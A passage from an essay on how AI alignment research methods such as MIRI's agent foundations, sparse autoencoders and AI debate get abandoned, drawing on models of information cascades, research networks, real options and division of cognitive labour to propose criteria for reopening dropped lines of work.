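A programme that needs 5 years has a 68% chance of finishing before AGI, and one that needs 20 years has a 21% chance. If there is an even chance of AGI within three years, these figures fall to 31% and 1%, a much larger proportional drop for the slower programme. A group can drop a slow programme for this reason without changing its opinion of the mathematics, and should reconsider if its forecast gets longer.

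MIRI was campaigning for the kind of halt that would lengthen the forecast. In the discussion under the June announcement, one commenter asked why an organisation seeking a pause would stop supporting research that could use the extra time. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations. The staff member thought it was good that the research existed.

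The reply suggests that time wasn't the only reason. According to a footnote in the January update, Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people this produced. They had concluded that the problem was too hard, and a 50-year pause wouldn't change that verdict unless it produced those people. Researchers who heard only that there was too little time might wrongly conclude that MIRI's leaders would return to the work if they had more time.

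A problem can also be ill-posed, meaning that no answer could meet all its requirements. MIRI did not give this as its reason for stopping, though mathematicians had shown that some requirements conflict. Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable process can approach beliefs that meet a certain set of reasonable-looking conditions, one of which is becoming certain of general laws after seeing enough cases. Garrabrant and colleagues dropped that condition and kept the others. This settled one part of the question, and the rest of the programme continued.

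The programme's basic concepts could be wrong, and proving theorems would not reveal it. Soares wrote in 2018 that researchers were still confused about how to name the alignment problem precisely. A reader of the January 2024 update suspected that MIRI had got some of its basic concepts wrong, and compared this to nineteenth-century physicists' decades-long search for the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. But the reader thought this was a reason for more people to try, using different concepts.

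### Whether understanding has to come first

Defenders of agent foundations argue that tests can't show a system is safe once it is clever enough to find unexpected solutions. Soares and Fallenstein describe an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation of only the parts that seemed relevant would not have produced this design.

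In a related argument in 2022, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, said that a rough measure of what people want may work well until something optimises hard against it, so researchers need definitions that hold up under such pressure. One of his examples was a device that leaks a radio signal. Engineers could reduce the signal's correlation with the secret data to zero, but an eavesdropper might still learn something from it. If the secret is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the signal is its square, the correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper could tell from the signal whether the secret is 0. *Mutual information*, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, is zero only if the signal reveals nothing about the secret. Wentworth hoped for equally reliable definitions of agency and values.

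The example is persuasive about the value of a good definition, but it doesn't show that one exists for values or agency, or that researchers can find it without studying the systems they worry about. A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the 2014 agenda, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. They thought the theory and the AI would have to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

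Soares and Fallenstein had partly conceded the point. They wanted both a precise statement of the problem and an explanation of why a particular system solves it, and they said the explanation would have to wait until the system existed. When they wrote, nobody knew what that system would look like. Researchers have since been able to examine large language models, but MIRI was poorly placed to do so. Soares wrote in 2018 that its researchers were not particularly focused on deep neural networks.

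In a footnote to the announcement, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the 2024 change of priorities. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium and long term, and wanted more of it to be empirical. She also suggested using experience from agent foundations to produce theory that could support safety standards.

The lack of progress is also weaker evidence than it looks, because few people had tried. The reader who mentioned the ether estimated that between 10 and 20 people had developed original approaches to the alignment problem, many of them with similar assumptions. If those assumptions were wrong, their failures were no more independent than repeated null results from the same flawed experiment. MIRI also didn't try to expand its Agent Foundations team in 2021 and 2022.

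MIRI's decision to stop putting its own money and staff into agent foundations was consistent with its forecast, and MIRI explained the change openly. Nobody can yet say whether the forecast was right. It would have been premature to conclude that this kind of theory isn't worth anyone's time, because that would have treated one organisation's estimate of the time left as a fact about the research. The critics have a stronger argument than lack of time, which is that in the decade after the agenda, its best result remained impractical by its creators' own account, and they had not shown how to apply it to a system that anyone was building.

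### Work since 2024 and cheaper proofs

The research continued on a smaller scale. One commenter on the team's departure described helping its members find a legal and financial home. The commenter at first thought the split was a bad mistake, but decided that the work would be healthier in an organisation that believed in it. Carnegie Mellon University hosted a conference on agent foundations in March 2025. That July, the UK's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million whose topics include complexity theory and game theory. These subjects overlap with agent foundations, but the fund covers alignment research much more broadly.

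Some of the old problems have also become more precise. Researchers had long said, mostly on informal grounds, that Hutter's AIXI fails as a model of an agent inside its environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to state these failures formally and prove that they occur. They concentrated on a variant that predicts its own actions and observations as one sequence. Others have built on logical induction, and *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty.

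AI systems that prove theorems could weaken the case for stopping, because they might make the mathematics much faster. The commenter who helped the team had wanted the research kept ready for a period when AI could assist with it. How much this would help depends on the share of research time spent on proofs. If a programme needed 20 more years and proofs took 30% of that time, making them instant would still leave 14 years of work. With an even chance of AGI within nine years, the programme's chance of finishing before AGI would rise from 21% to 34%.

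The proofs in logical induction fill dozens of pages, but the crucial step was finding a single condition that implies many properties. Somebody has to state a theorem before a theorem prover can prove it. Soares also expected deconfusion to be partly serial, because some confusions can't be cleared up until others have been. Running many provers at once would therefore not shorten that part of the work.

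Soares and Fallenstein chose their topics partly because they thought people couldn't safely delegate them to AI. Formal proof reduces this worry because a simple program can check each step, whether or not the system that wrote the proof is trustworthy. But a proof could pass every check and still use a definition of "correctable" or "aligned" that doesn't match what people mean by the word.

Advances that make proofs faster may also bring AGI closer. If instant proofs cut the programme from 20 years to 14, but the median time to AGI falls from nine years to six, the chance of finishing before AGI arrives is 20%, slightly lower than before the provers existed.

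## How one result becomes a field-wide verdict

MIRI's decision about agent foundations applied only to its own money and staff. A method goes out of favour across a field only when many other people make the same choice, and most of them will not have run the experiment or checked the argument. Some read the evidence and are convinced. Others see that respected colleagues have dropped the method and assume they had a good reason. Only the first group's decisions add to the case against the method.

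### Copying choices without seeing the evidence

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how sensible people can make the same mistake by copying one another. In its model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something, such as a new method. Each has some private evidence and can see what everyone before them chose, but not why. An *information cascade* begins when the earlier choices outweigh any private evidence the next person could have, so that person ignores their own.

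Suppose that a method works, that everyone starts out thinking it as likely to work as not, and that each signal is right with probability p = 0.6. Ana chooses first and follows her signal. Ben can work out Ana's signal from her choice. If his own agrees, he does the same as Ana. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. The possible outcomes are:

both reject: (1 − p)² + ½p(1 − p) = 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28

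both adopt: p² + ½p(1 − p) = 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48

they differ: p(1 − p) = 0.24

If Ana and Ben both rejected the method, Chloe will reject it too, even if her own signal is favourable. Her signal cancels Ana's, but Ben's choice still counts against the method, because he was more likely to reject it after a bad signal than after a good one. The next person therefore learns nothing from Chloe's choice and is in the same position she was, as is everyone after them.

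If Ana and Ben differ, their choices cancel and Chloe is in the same position Ana was. The 24% of groups still undecided at that point therefore split in the same proportions with each new pair of people, and the chance that a group ends up rejecting a method that works is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.48), or about 37%. If signals are right 70% of the time, the chance is 0.195 / 0.79, or about 25%. Fewer than one group in 1,000 would still be undecided after ten people.

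Watching everyone else hardly helps. Someone deciding alone would be wrong 40% of the time with the weaker signals and 30% with the stronger ones. If 101 people with the weaker signals published them and followed the majority of those signals, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time. The group has enough evidence to decide well, but most of it never becomes public.

The figures depend on the model's assumptions. The 37% would fall to 31% if Ben followed his own signal instead of tossing a coin. The model also allows only yes-or-no choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result that groups generally reach the right action when people can choose from a continuous range. A researcher who cuts the time spent on a method from 80% to 30% tells colleagues more than one who only stays or leaves.

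In the model, the group would also adopt a useless method 37% of the time, so the rush into sparse autoencoders after 2023 could have been a cascade just as easily as any later retreat.

A group can be wrong more often when the person who chooses first is slightly better informed than the rest. Suppose Ana chooses first and Ben second. If Ana's signal is right 61% of the time and everyone else's 60%, Ben defers to her even when his own signal disagrees. Everyone then copies Ana, and the group is wrong 39% of the time. If Ana's signal is right only 59% of the time, Ben follows his own, which gives later people more information, and the group is wrong about 34% of the time. In a field with a few prominent laboratories, whichever moves first can have far more influence than its extra knowledge justifies.

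Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on the evidence of the few people who chose before the copying began. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one public signal can make people use their own evidence again, even if it is slightly weaker than each person's private signal. With signals that are right 75% of the time, a group of 1,000 settles on the right choice 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if one extra signal becomes public on average, and to 98% with ten. A modest published result can therefore help a lot in a field where people have been copying each other.

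### When everyone sees the results

Scientists usually publish their data as well as their choices, which should prevent this kind of cascade. But a field can still abandon a good method after seeing all the results. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman explains this with an example about four medical researchers.

The four researchers put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each tests the treatment they think is better, so only the two most optimistic test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both get slightly unfavourable results, which happens 16% of the time. After they share the results, the four estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All four are now below 50%, so nobody tests the new treatment again. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate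 would have fallen only to about 56%, and she would have run another trial.

Wrongly dropping a new method is worse than wrongly adopting it. Once all researchers have returned to the old method, their work produces no evidence about the new one, so the mistake can't be corrected. If they wrongly adopt the new method, they keep testing it and eventually find out.

Zollman ran computer simulations of groups with different patterns of communication. Groups reached the right answer faster but missed it more often when everyone saw everyone's results than when each member saw only two neighbours' results. In groups of six, disappointing results made about four times as many people change course in the fully connected network as in the most reliable one. Sparse communication helped because a run of unlucky results reached only a few people, while others kept testing.

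Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a much wider range of settings. Zollman had set the new method to succeed 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the advantage of sparse communication fell below two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained less from sparse communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected groups were right 99.12% of the time and sparse ones 100%. The sparse groups took an average of 1,977 rounds to settle, while the fully connected groups took 20.

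Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that limiting communication between researchers helps only when there are few researchers, little data per round and a small difference between the methods. Even then they preferred other remedies, such as having some researchers keep exploring unpopular options, or requiring more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. They also warned that nobody knows which real communities resemble the model.

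Alignment research meets some of those conditions, since few groups work on any one method and many experiments are small. But the effect also requires a very small difference between the methods. It vanished at 52.5%, where the gap between them is about 1.6 standard errors of one researcher's results in a round. In the 2023 NYU study, a ten-point advantage for debate would have been 1.86 standard errors. If several groups ran independent studies of that size, they would have little reason to hide their results from one another. A flaw in a shared experimental design would be a bigger risk, and none of these simulations includes one.

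### One study counted ten times

Agreement among researchers is not evidence that they copied one another, because everyone who reads a good study should reach a similar conclusion. A field that abandons a method for that reason has behaved well. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of thirty years of research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) note that learning by watching others can lead people astray but can also combine information efficiently.

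One null result can make a field too pessimistic about a method if observers count each group that leaves as separate evidence. A null result from a study with 40% power lowers a method's chance of working from 30% to 21%. If ten groups read that study and leave, an observer who assumes that each ran its own study of the same quality would put the chance at 0.4%. That estimate is about fifty times too low, even though all ten groups read the study correctly.

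People may also follow others because they want to fit in, whatever they believe about the method. Weatherall and O'Connor (2023), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, model scientists who, other things being equal, prefer to act as their neighbours do. In a cascade, by contrast, people copy others only because they think those others know something. The difference matters for a revival because, according to Bikhchandani and colleagues, conformity that depends on sanctions, shared rewards or a taste for fitting in gets stronger as more people join, whereas a cascade stays easy to break. If a field ignores good new evidence for a method, a cascade is therefore an unlikely explanation.

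### The perceptron controversy

The neural network is the best-known dismissed method in artificial intelligence. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed the *perceptron*, an early network that learned to sort patterns. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what perceptrons can't compute.

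The most famous example is *exclusive or*, which should give yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. A perceptron for it would have two weights, w₁ and w₂, and a threshold t. It must output no when both inputs are off, so t cannot be negative. It must output yes for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. Their sum then exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so whatever the weights, the perceptron wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on.

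A network with an extra layer solves the problem easily. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are on, and the output unit turns on if the first condition holds and the second doesn't. The difficulty was finding a general way to train networks with more than one layer. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending perceptrons would be a "sterile" direction, but they had not proved it. *Back-propagation*, a method of training multilayer networks, became widely used in the 1980s, and today's language models depend on it.

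The sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, gives reasons to doubt the familiar story that *Perceptrons* halted neural network research for nearly twenty years. He places the controversy in the late 1950s and early 1960s, well before the book came out. He argues that abandoning neural networks became the official conclusion because a rival approach, symbolic AI, was gaining institutions, authority and control of resources. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as symbols and manipulates them with explicit rules. Olazaran also found that people who knew the subject had considerable room to interpret the same proofs differently.

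On that account, the retreat from neural networks was not mainly a cascade, because researchers had more to go on than each other's choices and the winning side also had influence over money and jobs. That would explain why the verdict lasted so long. In his doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Olazaran dates the closing of the controversy to the late 1960s and its reopening to the late 1980s. He writes that the losing side in such a dispute usually has to choose between accepting the winners' view and working in isolation until it gets a chance to challenge it.

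His method is limited because he assumes that technical superiority results from settling a controversy and so can't be what settles it. This rules out in advance the possibility that many people left because the evidence was good. Some of the evidence was good, since the proofs were correct and researchers had no satisfactory way to train larger networks. The verdict on single-layer perceptrons has held, but the one on networks with more layers was premature, and would have been even if back-propagation had never worked, because nobody had shown that training them was impossible.

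Both versions of the history also suited the people who told them. While symbolic AI was dominant, the proofs justified its position. After neural networks returned, Olazaran writes, people rewrote the official history. Papert (1988) admitted he was not neutral, but complained that the standard account cast him in a "romantic story" with "fairytale resonances", which he thought added to the excitement around the revived field. A story about a wrongful dismissal makes a revival more impressive, so anyone who uses the perceptron case to defend another abandoned method should check how much of the story is true.

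### How researchers received the 2025 SAE post

The Google DeepMind post of March 2025 met many of the conditions for a cascade. A prominent team that had invested heavily in SAEs, and had supplied many of the SAEs other researchers used, publicly announced that it was turning to other work. People who read only the summary learned that a respected group had moved on and that linear probes had done better than SAEs in one experiment.

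In the full post, Smith and colleagues wrote that they were "not committing to giving up on SAEs" and listed successes as well as failures. They also said it was extremely hard to tell which flaws in SAEs were fundamental and which were fixable. The person who chose the post for LessWrong's list of recommended reading praised the team for changing its mind by the right amount.

A team member still worried about how the post would come across, and told Marks it was awkward to announce the change of mind alongside research that was only one of its causes, though a more "emotionally salient" one. The team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved. A reader who remembered only the experiment would therefore think a single test had settled the matter, which the team did not believe.

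Later citations left out some of the detail. Peng and colleagues write in their 2026 position paper that the team announced it would "deprioritize research into SAEs", but the team had written "fundamental SAE research" and "for the moment". They also present the decision as a response to two papers by other groups, although the team had given several other reasons. The change is small, and Peng and colleagues had no reason to exaggerate the verdict, since they were defending SAEs. Qualifications can disappear simply because a citation has to be short. The 2022 debate researchers had also limited their first conclusion, and anyone who repeated only their paper's title would have left out those limits.

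The evidence the team cited was also less varied than it might appear from the number of papers. The DeepMind experiment, the 113-task comparison and AxBench all relied mainly on Google's Gemma 2 models, and the 113-task study shared two researchers with the DeepMind team. Groups that read all three papers carefully would avoid merely copying a verdict, but they could still agree with the papers and all be wrong if SAEs happened to work badly on Gemma 2.

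The comments under the post did not look much like a cascade. Marks thought the results counted more against interpretability than against SAEs, and put only about 35% of interpretability's expected value in finding problems nobody had anticipated, which many others saw as the most promising use of SAEs. Another commenter thought the experiment was unfair to SAEs because it started from a human concept and then looked for it in the model. Someone who had worked on the early experiments had become less hopeful about interpretability in general. They weighed the same evidence differently, whereas in a cascade they would have stopped using their own judgement. But people who write long comments are the least likely to be copying others, and the comments don't include people who quietly chose another project.

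One comment described evidence that had gone largely unnoticed before the post. In 2023, participants in MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, found that the difference of means worked well for both classifying and steering. They did not compare it with SAEs, which were only just becoming popular, and the results appeared only as a single figure in a larger paper. The commenter thought the results should have had more attention, because people might have invested less in SAEs to begin with if more of them had known how strong simple baselines were.

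Research on SAEs also continued, including at Google DeepMind with Gemma Scope 2. Peng and colleagues cite other work from 2025 on the cost advantages of SAEs. At least six SAE papers followed in 2026, including the tests on artificial data, the check of SAE benchmarks and the partial rebuttal of AxBench. Three of the six mainly examined defects in SAEs or how researchers evaluate them, the kind of work the DeepMind researchers had asked others to do in their post.

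This is good evidence that the post didn't end the research, but weaker evidence that it had no effect. Some of the projects may have begun before March 2025, and researchers who had already learned to train SAEs had a reason to keep using them. Newcomers choosing their first topic, and the funders and training programmes that advise them, had less to lose by following the DeepMind team. The direct test would be to count grants, trainee projects and new papers about SAEs before and after the post, and do the same for other interpretability methods in case interest in the whole subject changed too.

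The reasons researchers give for giving up on SAEs would also help to separate copying from agreement. Someone persuaded by the evidence should be able to name the tasks SAEs failed on and should still consider them for untested tasks, while someone following the team is more likely to say that DeepMind stopped working on them. The two groups should also respond differently to a strong result for SAEs in discovering unknown concepts. The persuaded researchers would have a reason to use SAEs for that purpose but would still prefer linear probes for detecting harmful requests, while those who had been copying would probably wait to see whether DeepMind went back to SAEs.

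## The cost of stopping too early and rules for reopening a line of work

When most researchers leave a method, whether because the evidence convinced them or because others were leaving, they also lose much of the ability to return to it. They move to other subjects and forget unpublished details, such as which settings to avoid. Their software stops working as the programs it depends on change. If a larger model or a better test later makes the method worth trying again, there may be nobody ready to try it.

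How much is lost when a line of work stops depends on what the researchers leave behind. The experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* ran on an extended version of code that Samuel Arnesen had written for debate research at NYU, and the team also consulted Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study. MIRI left much less when it gave up its 2017 project, because it had kept most of the technical details private.

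Work can also continue under another name. In the discussion under *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, one participant argued that an agenda was still being pursued although its flagship team no longer existed, and pointed to OpenAI's Alignment Science group. Outsiders may find it hard to tell how much of the work has survived. In a 2025 review, Arb Research listed OpenAI's many safety teams but found no named successor to Superalignment, the team OpenAI had set up to work on controlling AI more capable than people.

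### When a small effort beats funding or closure

Dixit and Pindyck (1994) studied firms deciding whether to build a factory when they can't recover the money and the future is uncertain. Waiting has value because it brings better information, though never complete information. A firm that builds now gives up this *option value*, so the factory's true cost is higher than the construction cost. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the costs. They applied the same analysis to scrapping a project. Closing a research group is also hard to reverse, so a funder may do better to wait before closing one.

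Suppose a method fails on today's models, but there is a 10% chance that models will change within three years in a way that makes it work. Developing the method costs £6 million and produces something worth £30 million if the models change, and nothing if they don't. The funder could also pay two people £1 million over the three years to maintain the software and test each new model, and then pay for full development only if a test succeeds. The expected values, in millions of pounds, are:

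fund fully now: 0.1 × 30 − 6 = −3

close: 0

keep two people: 0.1 × (30 − 6) − 1 = 1.4

If the probability is q instead of 10%, the small effort is worth 24q − 1. Its value is negative when q is below 1/24, or about 4.2%. Full funding is worth 30q − 6, which is more than the small effort only when q is above about 83%.

Closing the line of work may be worth more than zero, because another group might notice the change and start again. If that happens half the time, and rebuilding a team adds £10 million to the cost, closing is worth 0.5 × 14q, or 7q. The small effort is then worth keeping only if q is at least 5.9%.

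The two people also have to recognise the change. If their tests have an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm that triggers full development, the small effort is worth about £0.65 million at q = 10%. If the chance of detection is only 40%, the effort loses about £0.3 million, so a token project with a weak test can be worse than closing.

Some companies appear to think this way about research. McGrath and Nerkar (2004), in *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies*, analysed a large sample of pharmaceutical patents and found that the firms' investments were consistent with options reasoning. This is evidence of how firms behave, but it doesn't prove that the approach benefits them.

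### Which method to try first

A funder with several neglected methods has to decide where to start. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a version of this problem in which a searcher, Pandora, faces closed boxes. Opening a box costs money and reveals a reward, and at the end she keeps only the best reward she has found.

Weitzman gives each box a *reservation price*, the certain reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If a box contains a reward R with probability p and otherwise nothing, costs c to open, and opens at once, the price is

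z = R − c/p

She should open the box with the highest z, and stop once she holds a reward larger than the z of every closed box.

The method with the higher expected profit isn't always the one to try first. Suppose one method has a 60% chance of yielding £10 million and costs £2 million to try, and a long shot has a 10% chance of yielding £60 million and costs £3 million. The safer method has the higher expected profit, £4 million against £3 million. But its reservation price is about £6.7 million and the long shot's is £30 million, so the long shot should go first. If it succeeds, the funder can skip the safer method. If the funder starts with the safer method, the long shot is worth trying whatever happens. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives the same explanation for a similar example of Weitzman's.

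The order makes little difference to the total. Starting with the long shot is worth £6.6 million on average, and starting with the safer method is worth £6.4 million. Trying only the safer method is worth £4 million, so never trying the long shot would be a bigger mistake than trying the two in the wrong order.

The formula also shows how far a failed experiment should move a method down the queue. A method with a reward of 100, a cost of 10 and a 30% chance of success has a reservation price of 67. After a null result from a study with 40% power, the chance falls to 21% and the price to 53. After a null result from a study with 90% power, the chance falls to 4% and the price is negative, so the method should not be tried again. Any method whose chance of success is above c/R, here 10%, should stay in the queue.

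Weitzman warned that his rule doesn't easily generalise. It assumes that opening a box shows for certain what is inside, that the boxes are independent, and that Pandora opens them one at a time. Alignment research breaks all three assumptions. Experiments can miss a real effect, several methods rely on the same idea that concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations, and many groups work at once. Weitzman thought the rule might still be a rough guide to ranking projects.

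### Dividing researchers among rival methods

A community of researchers can pursue several approaches at once, but each member may prefer the most promising one. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) illustrates the problem with eighteenth-century chemistry. Suppose an experiment at noon moved the support for the phlogiston theory of burning from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, they would all switch that afternoon. Each decision would be reasonable, but the community would have stopped exploring a theory that was almost as likely to be right as its rival.

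Kitcher gives a formula for a better division of labour. Suppose that n people working on a method have a probability p(1 − e^(−kn)) of success, where p is the limit they would approach with unlimited help and k measures how much each extra person adds. If there are N people and two methods, and only one method can succeed, the best number to put on the stronger method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

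With 20 researchers, k = 0.2, and limits of 0.6 and 0.2, the formula puts 13 people on the stronger method and seven on the weaker one, which gives the community a 71% chance of success. If all 20 chose the stronger method, the chance would be 59%.

Ambition can help spread researchers across methods. If everyone who worked on the successful method had an equal chance of a prize, some would join the weaker method because they would share the prize with fewer people. In this example, 18 people end up on the stronger method and two on the weaker one, and the community's chance of success is 65%. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. Nobody gains by being the first to switch to such a method, but a laboratory director who moves a whole group can make it viable.

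In Kitcher's model, people can believe that a method will probably fail and still be right to work on it, because enough others are working on the more promising one. The model gives no reason to think the weaker method is better than it looks. Kitcher mentions Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents.

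In the model, people move freely between methods, but Kitcher notes that the difficulty of retraining may hinder changes of field. *Some Remarks on the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015) discusses the practical difficulties of moving scientists between methods and argues that institutions, as well as individual incentives, may play a major role in reaching a good division of labor. In alignment, a funder could pay for a minority position that few people would choose for their careers.

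### How long to persist

Neither model includes a rule for when a minority should give up. The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged a research programme by how it changes over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he called a programme progressive if it keeps predicting otherwise unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true. Newton's theory did this by predicting the return of Halley's comet. A programme is degenerating if it makes no new predictions, or if its predictions fail and its supporters keep explaining the failures afterwards.

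Lakatos thought it could be reasonable to continue with a research programme that faced contrary evidence, or even contradicted itself, as Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom did. He also insisted that degenerating programmes sometimes recover. It's less clear whether he thought people should stay with a degenerating one until a better rival appears.

Lakatos's distinction is useful for judging revivals. After the 2022 debate experiments failed, the claim that debate helps only when the judge lacks something could have been an excuse, but it correctly predicted that hiding the story would help. The 2026 finding that a critic must outperform the judge has weaker support, because the team found it by comparing five pairs of models after seeing the results. It would count as progress in his sense if it correctly predicted the results for new pairs.

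But since any programme might recover, Lakatos's account never requires anyone to close one. The limit has to come from the cost of continuing.

### The cost of revivals and verdicts that held

The option example treated the two people as if they would otherwise produce nothing of value. If other research produces £2 of benefit for every £1 spent, the small effort loses £0.2 million at a probability of 10% and needs at least 11% to be worthwhile. If other research produces £3 for every £1, the small effort needs 25%. Defenders of a dropped method have to show that it beats the best alternative use of the same people, which is hard in a field with few experienced researchers.

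Kitcher's formula leads to a similar conclusion for small fields. With five researchers instead of 20, and the same figures otherwise, everyone should work on the stronger method. Working on alternatives makes sense only once a field has so many researchers that adding more to the stronger method would help little.

Researchers who keep retesting every dropped method will also eventually revive some that don't work. If a method is useless and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one apparent success.

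Some negative verdicts have held after other researchers re-examined them. Guided backpropagation, which maps the pixels that supposedly explain an image classifier's answer, failed sanity checks in 2018. Yona and Greenfeld later showed that its maps do depend on the model in some artificial tasks, and Binder and colleagues found that it did well on a blurring test. Neither study showed that it could help debug an ordinary classifier. Attribution patching, which brought gradients to language models, started from the plain gradient rather than guided backpropagation.

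MIRI's 2017 project is another candidate, since MIRI did not return to it. That supports the verdict less than failed attempts by other capable researchers to overturn it would. Other groups couldn't make such attempts because they had never seen the methods.

### What to write down when stopping

A group that stops a line of work can make later decisions easier by leaving a short record. The record should give the conditions of the failed test, the smallest effect the test could detect, the sizes of the models, and the baselines. A later reader can then see, for example, that the judges could read the story, or that no model had more than 8 billion parameters. The record should also state a *reopening criterion*, the change that would justify another attempt.

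A good criterion for reopening a line of work takes little work to check and doesn't require repeating the whole experiment. It also needs a date and a person responsible for checking it. The group should write it before new results arrive, because afterwards almost any development can seem to justify reopening. Repeated attempts produce false successes, so the record should count earlier retests, and a success should need confirmation from a separate experiment.

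Here is what such a record might contain for three of the cases:

| | Debate with one pair of models | Sparse autoencoders for detection | Agent foundations at MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Programming problems, nothing hidden from the judge | Harmful requests with new disguises | No experiment, only a forecast and a judgement of difficulty |
| Smallest detectable effect | About 3 points of macro-F1 | No improvement possible, because the baseline scored 0.999 | Does not apply |
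| Models | Critic with 120 billion parameters, judge with 20 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | Does not apply |
| Baseline | The same model defending its answer without a critic | Linear probe | Other uses of MIRI's money and staff |
| Retest when | The critic outperforms the judge, and the judge checks its objections | Reconstructions lose almost no useful information, and the task is hard for linear probes | Forecasts lengthen or the research speeds up, and the difficulty looks smaller |

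The debate column describes one of the two pairs in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that showed no clear gain from a critic. The judge's score rose by 1.4 points (p = 0.23), which implies that the test would probably have detected a gain of a little over three points. This null result is informative because the smallest gain in the three successful pairs was about seven points.

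To check the criterion, a team gives the critic and the judge the same answers and asks each separately which are correct. In the failed pairs, the critic was slightly worse than the judge or ahead by only 0.7 points. In the successful pairs, judges who saw the critic's opinion scored within three points of the critic. The team then runs some debates and reads the judge's reasoning. When successful judges reached a correct verdict in a debate, they had checked the answer for themselves at least 91% of the time, compared with 16 to 53% for the others.

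An easier criterion, that the debating model is better at checking answers than at producing them, would have been misleading. All five pairs met it, but two showed no gain from debate. The better criterion has limits too. The researchers say it doesn't carry over neatly to debates in which each side must defend an assigned answer. They also found that simplifying the judge's prompt cut the gain in one pair from 14 points to 7.3, because the simpler prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic. A record should therefore include the prompts.

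The DeepMind team had already run a suitable quick check for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) when it measured how much performance a linear probe lost by reading the SAE's reconstruction. Anyone with a new SAE design could repeat that check first. A similar loss would be a good reason not to repeat the full comparison, though a smaller one would not prove that the new SAE was useful. The retest also needs a harder task. This criterion covers only the detection of known concepts. For discovering unknown concepts, the relevant change would be SAEs beating semantic search in an auditing game.

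The criterion for reopening agent foundations depends on which reason for stopping mattered. If the reason was lack of time, a programme that needs 20 more years would have an even chance of finishing before AGI once the median forecast for AGI reached 20 years. A halt to AI development could lengthen the forecast that far, and faster research would shorten the programme. If the reason was the difficulty of the problem, more time would not be enough, and a more relevant sign would be a theorem that applied to a system somebody was building.

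### Rules in use by 2026

Formal reopening rules are hard to find in alignment research. The DeepMind team's conditions for returning to basic SAE work come close, but they include no threshold or date.

Funders also stop work for reasons that later events can test. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI to build AI systems with verifiable safety guarantees. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, it had planned to award £18 million to a non-profit to develop a general-purpose workflow for building such systems, which was one part of the programme. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* required the winning team to report progress against agreed technical milestones.

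ARIA cancelled the competition before choosing a winner. In November 2025, it explained that it would probably have selected nobody, because it now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without a dedicated team (ARIA, 2025). It based this on the trend across the last four or five frontier models in data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the effort went instead into a more ambitious version of the programme's tools and their use in cybersecurity.

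ARIA expected AI companies to supply the missing part; it did not find that the approach had failed. Stopping therefore loses less, because the approach can still be pursued elsewhere. ARIA's reasoning also suggests reopening the work if new models turn out to lack the expected capabilities, since the argument for funding a team would then return.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code that would make such records more common. It asks researchers to specify outcomes in advance, report null results alongside successes, and say when they will reconsider publishing anything they withhold. The last requirement concerns secrecy, but a group that stops work on a method could likewise say when it will reconsider that decision.

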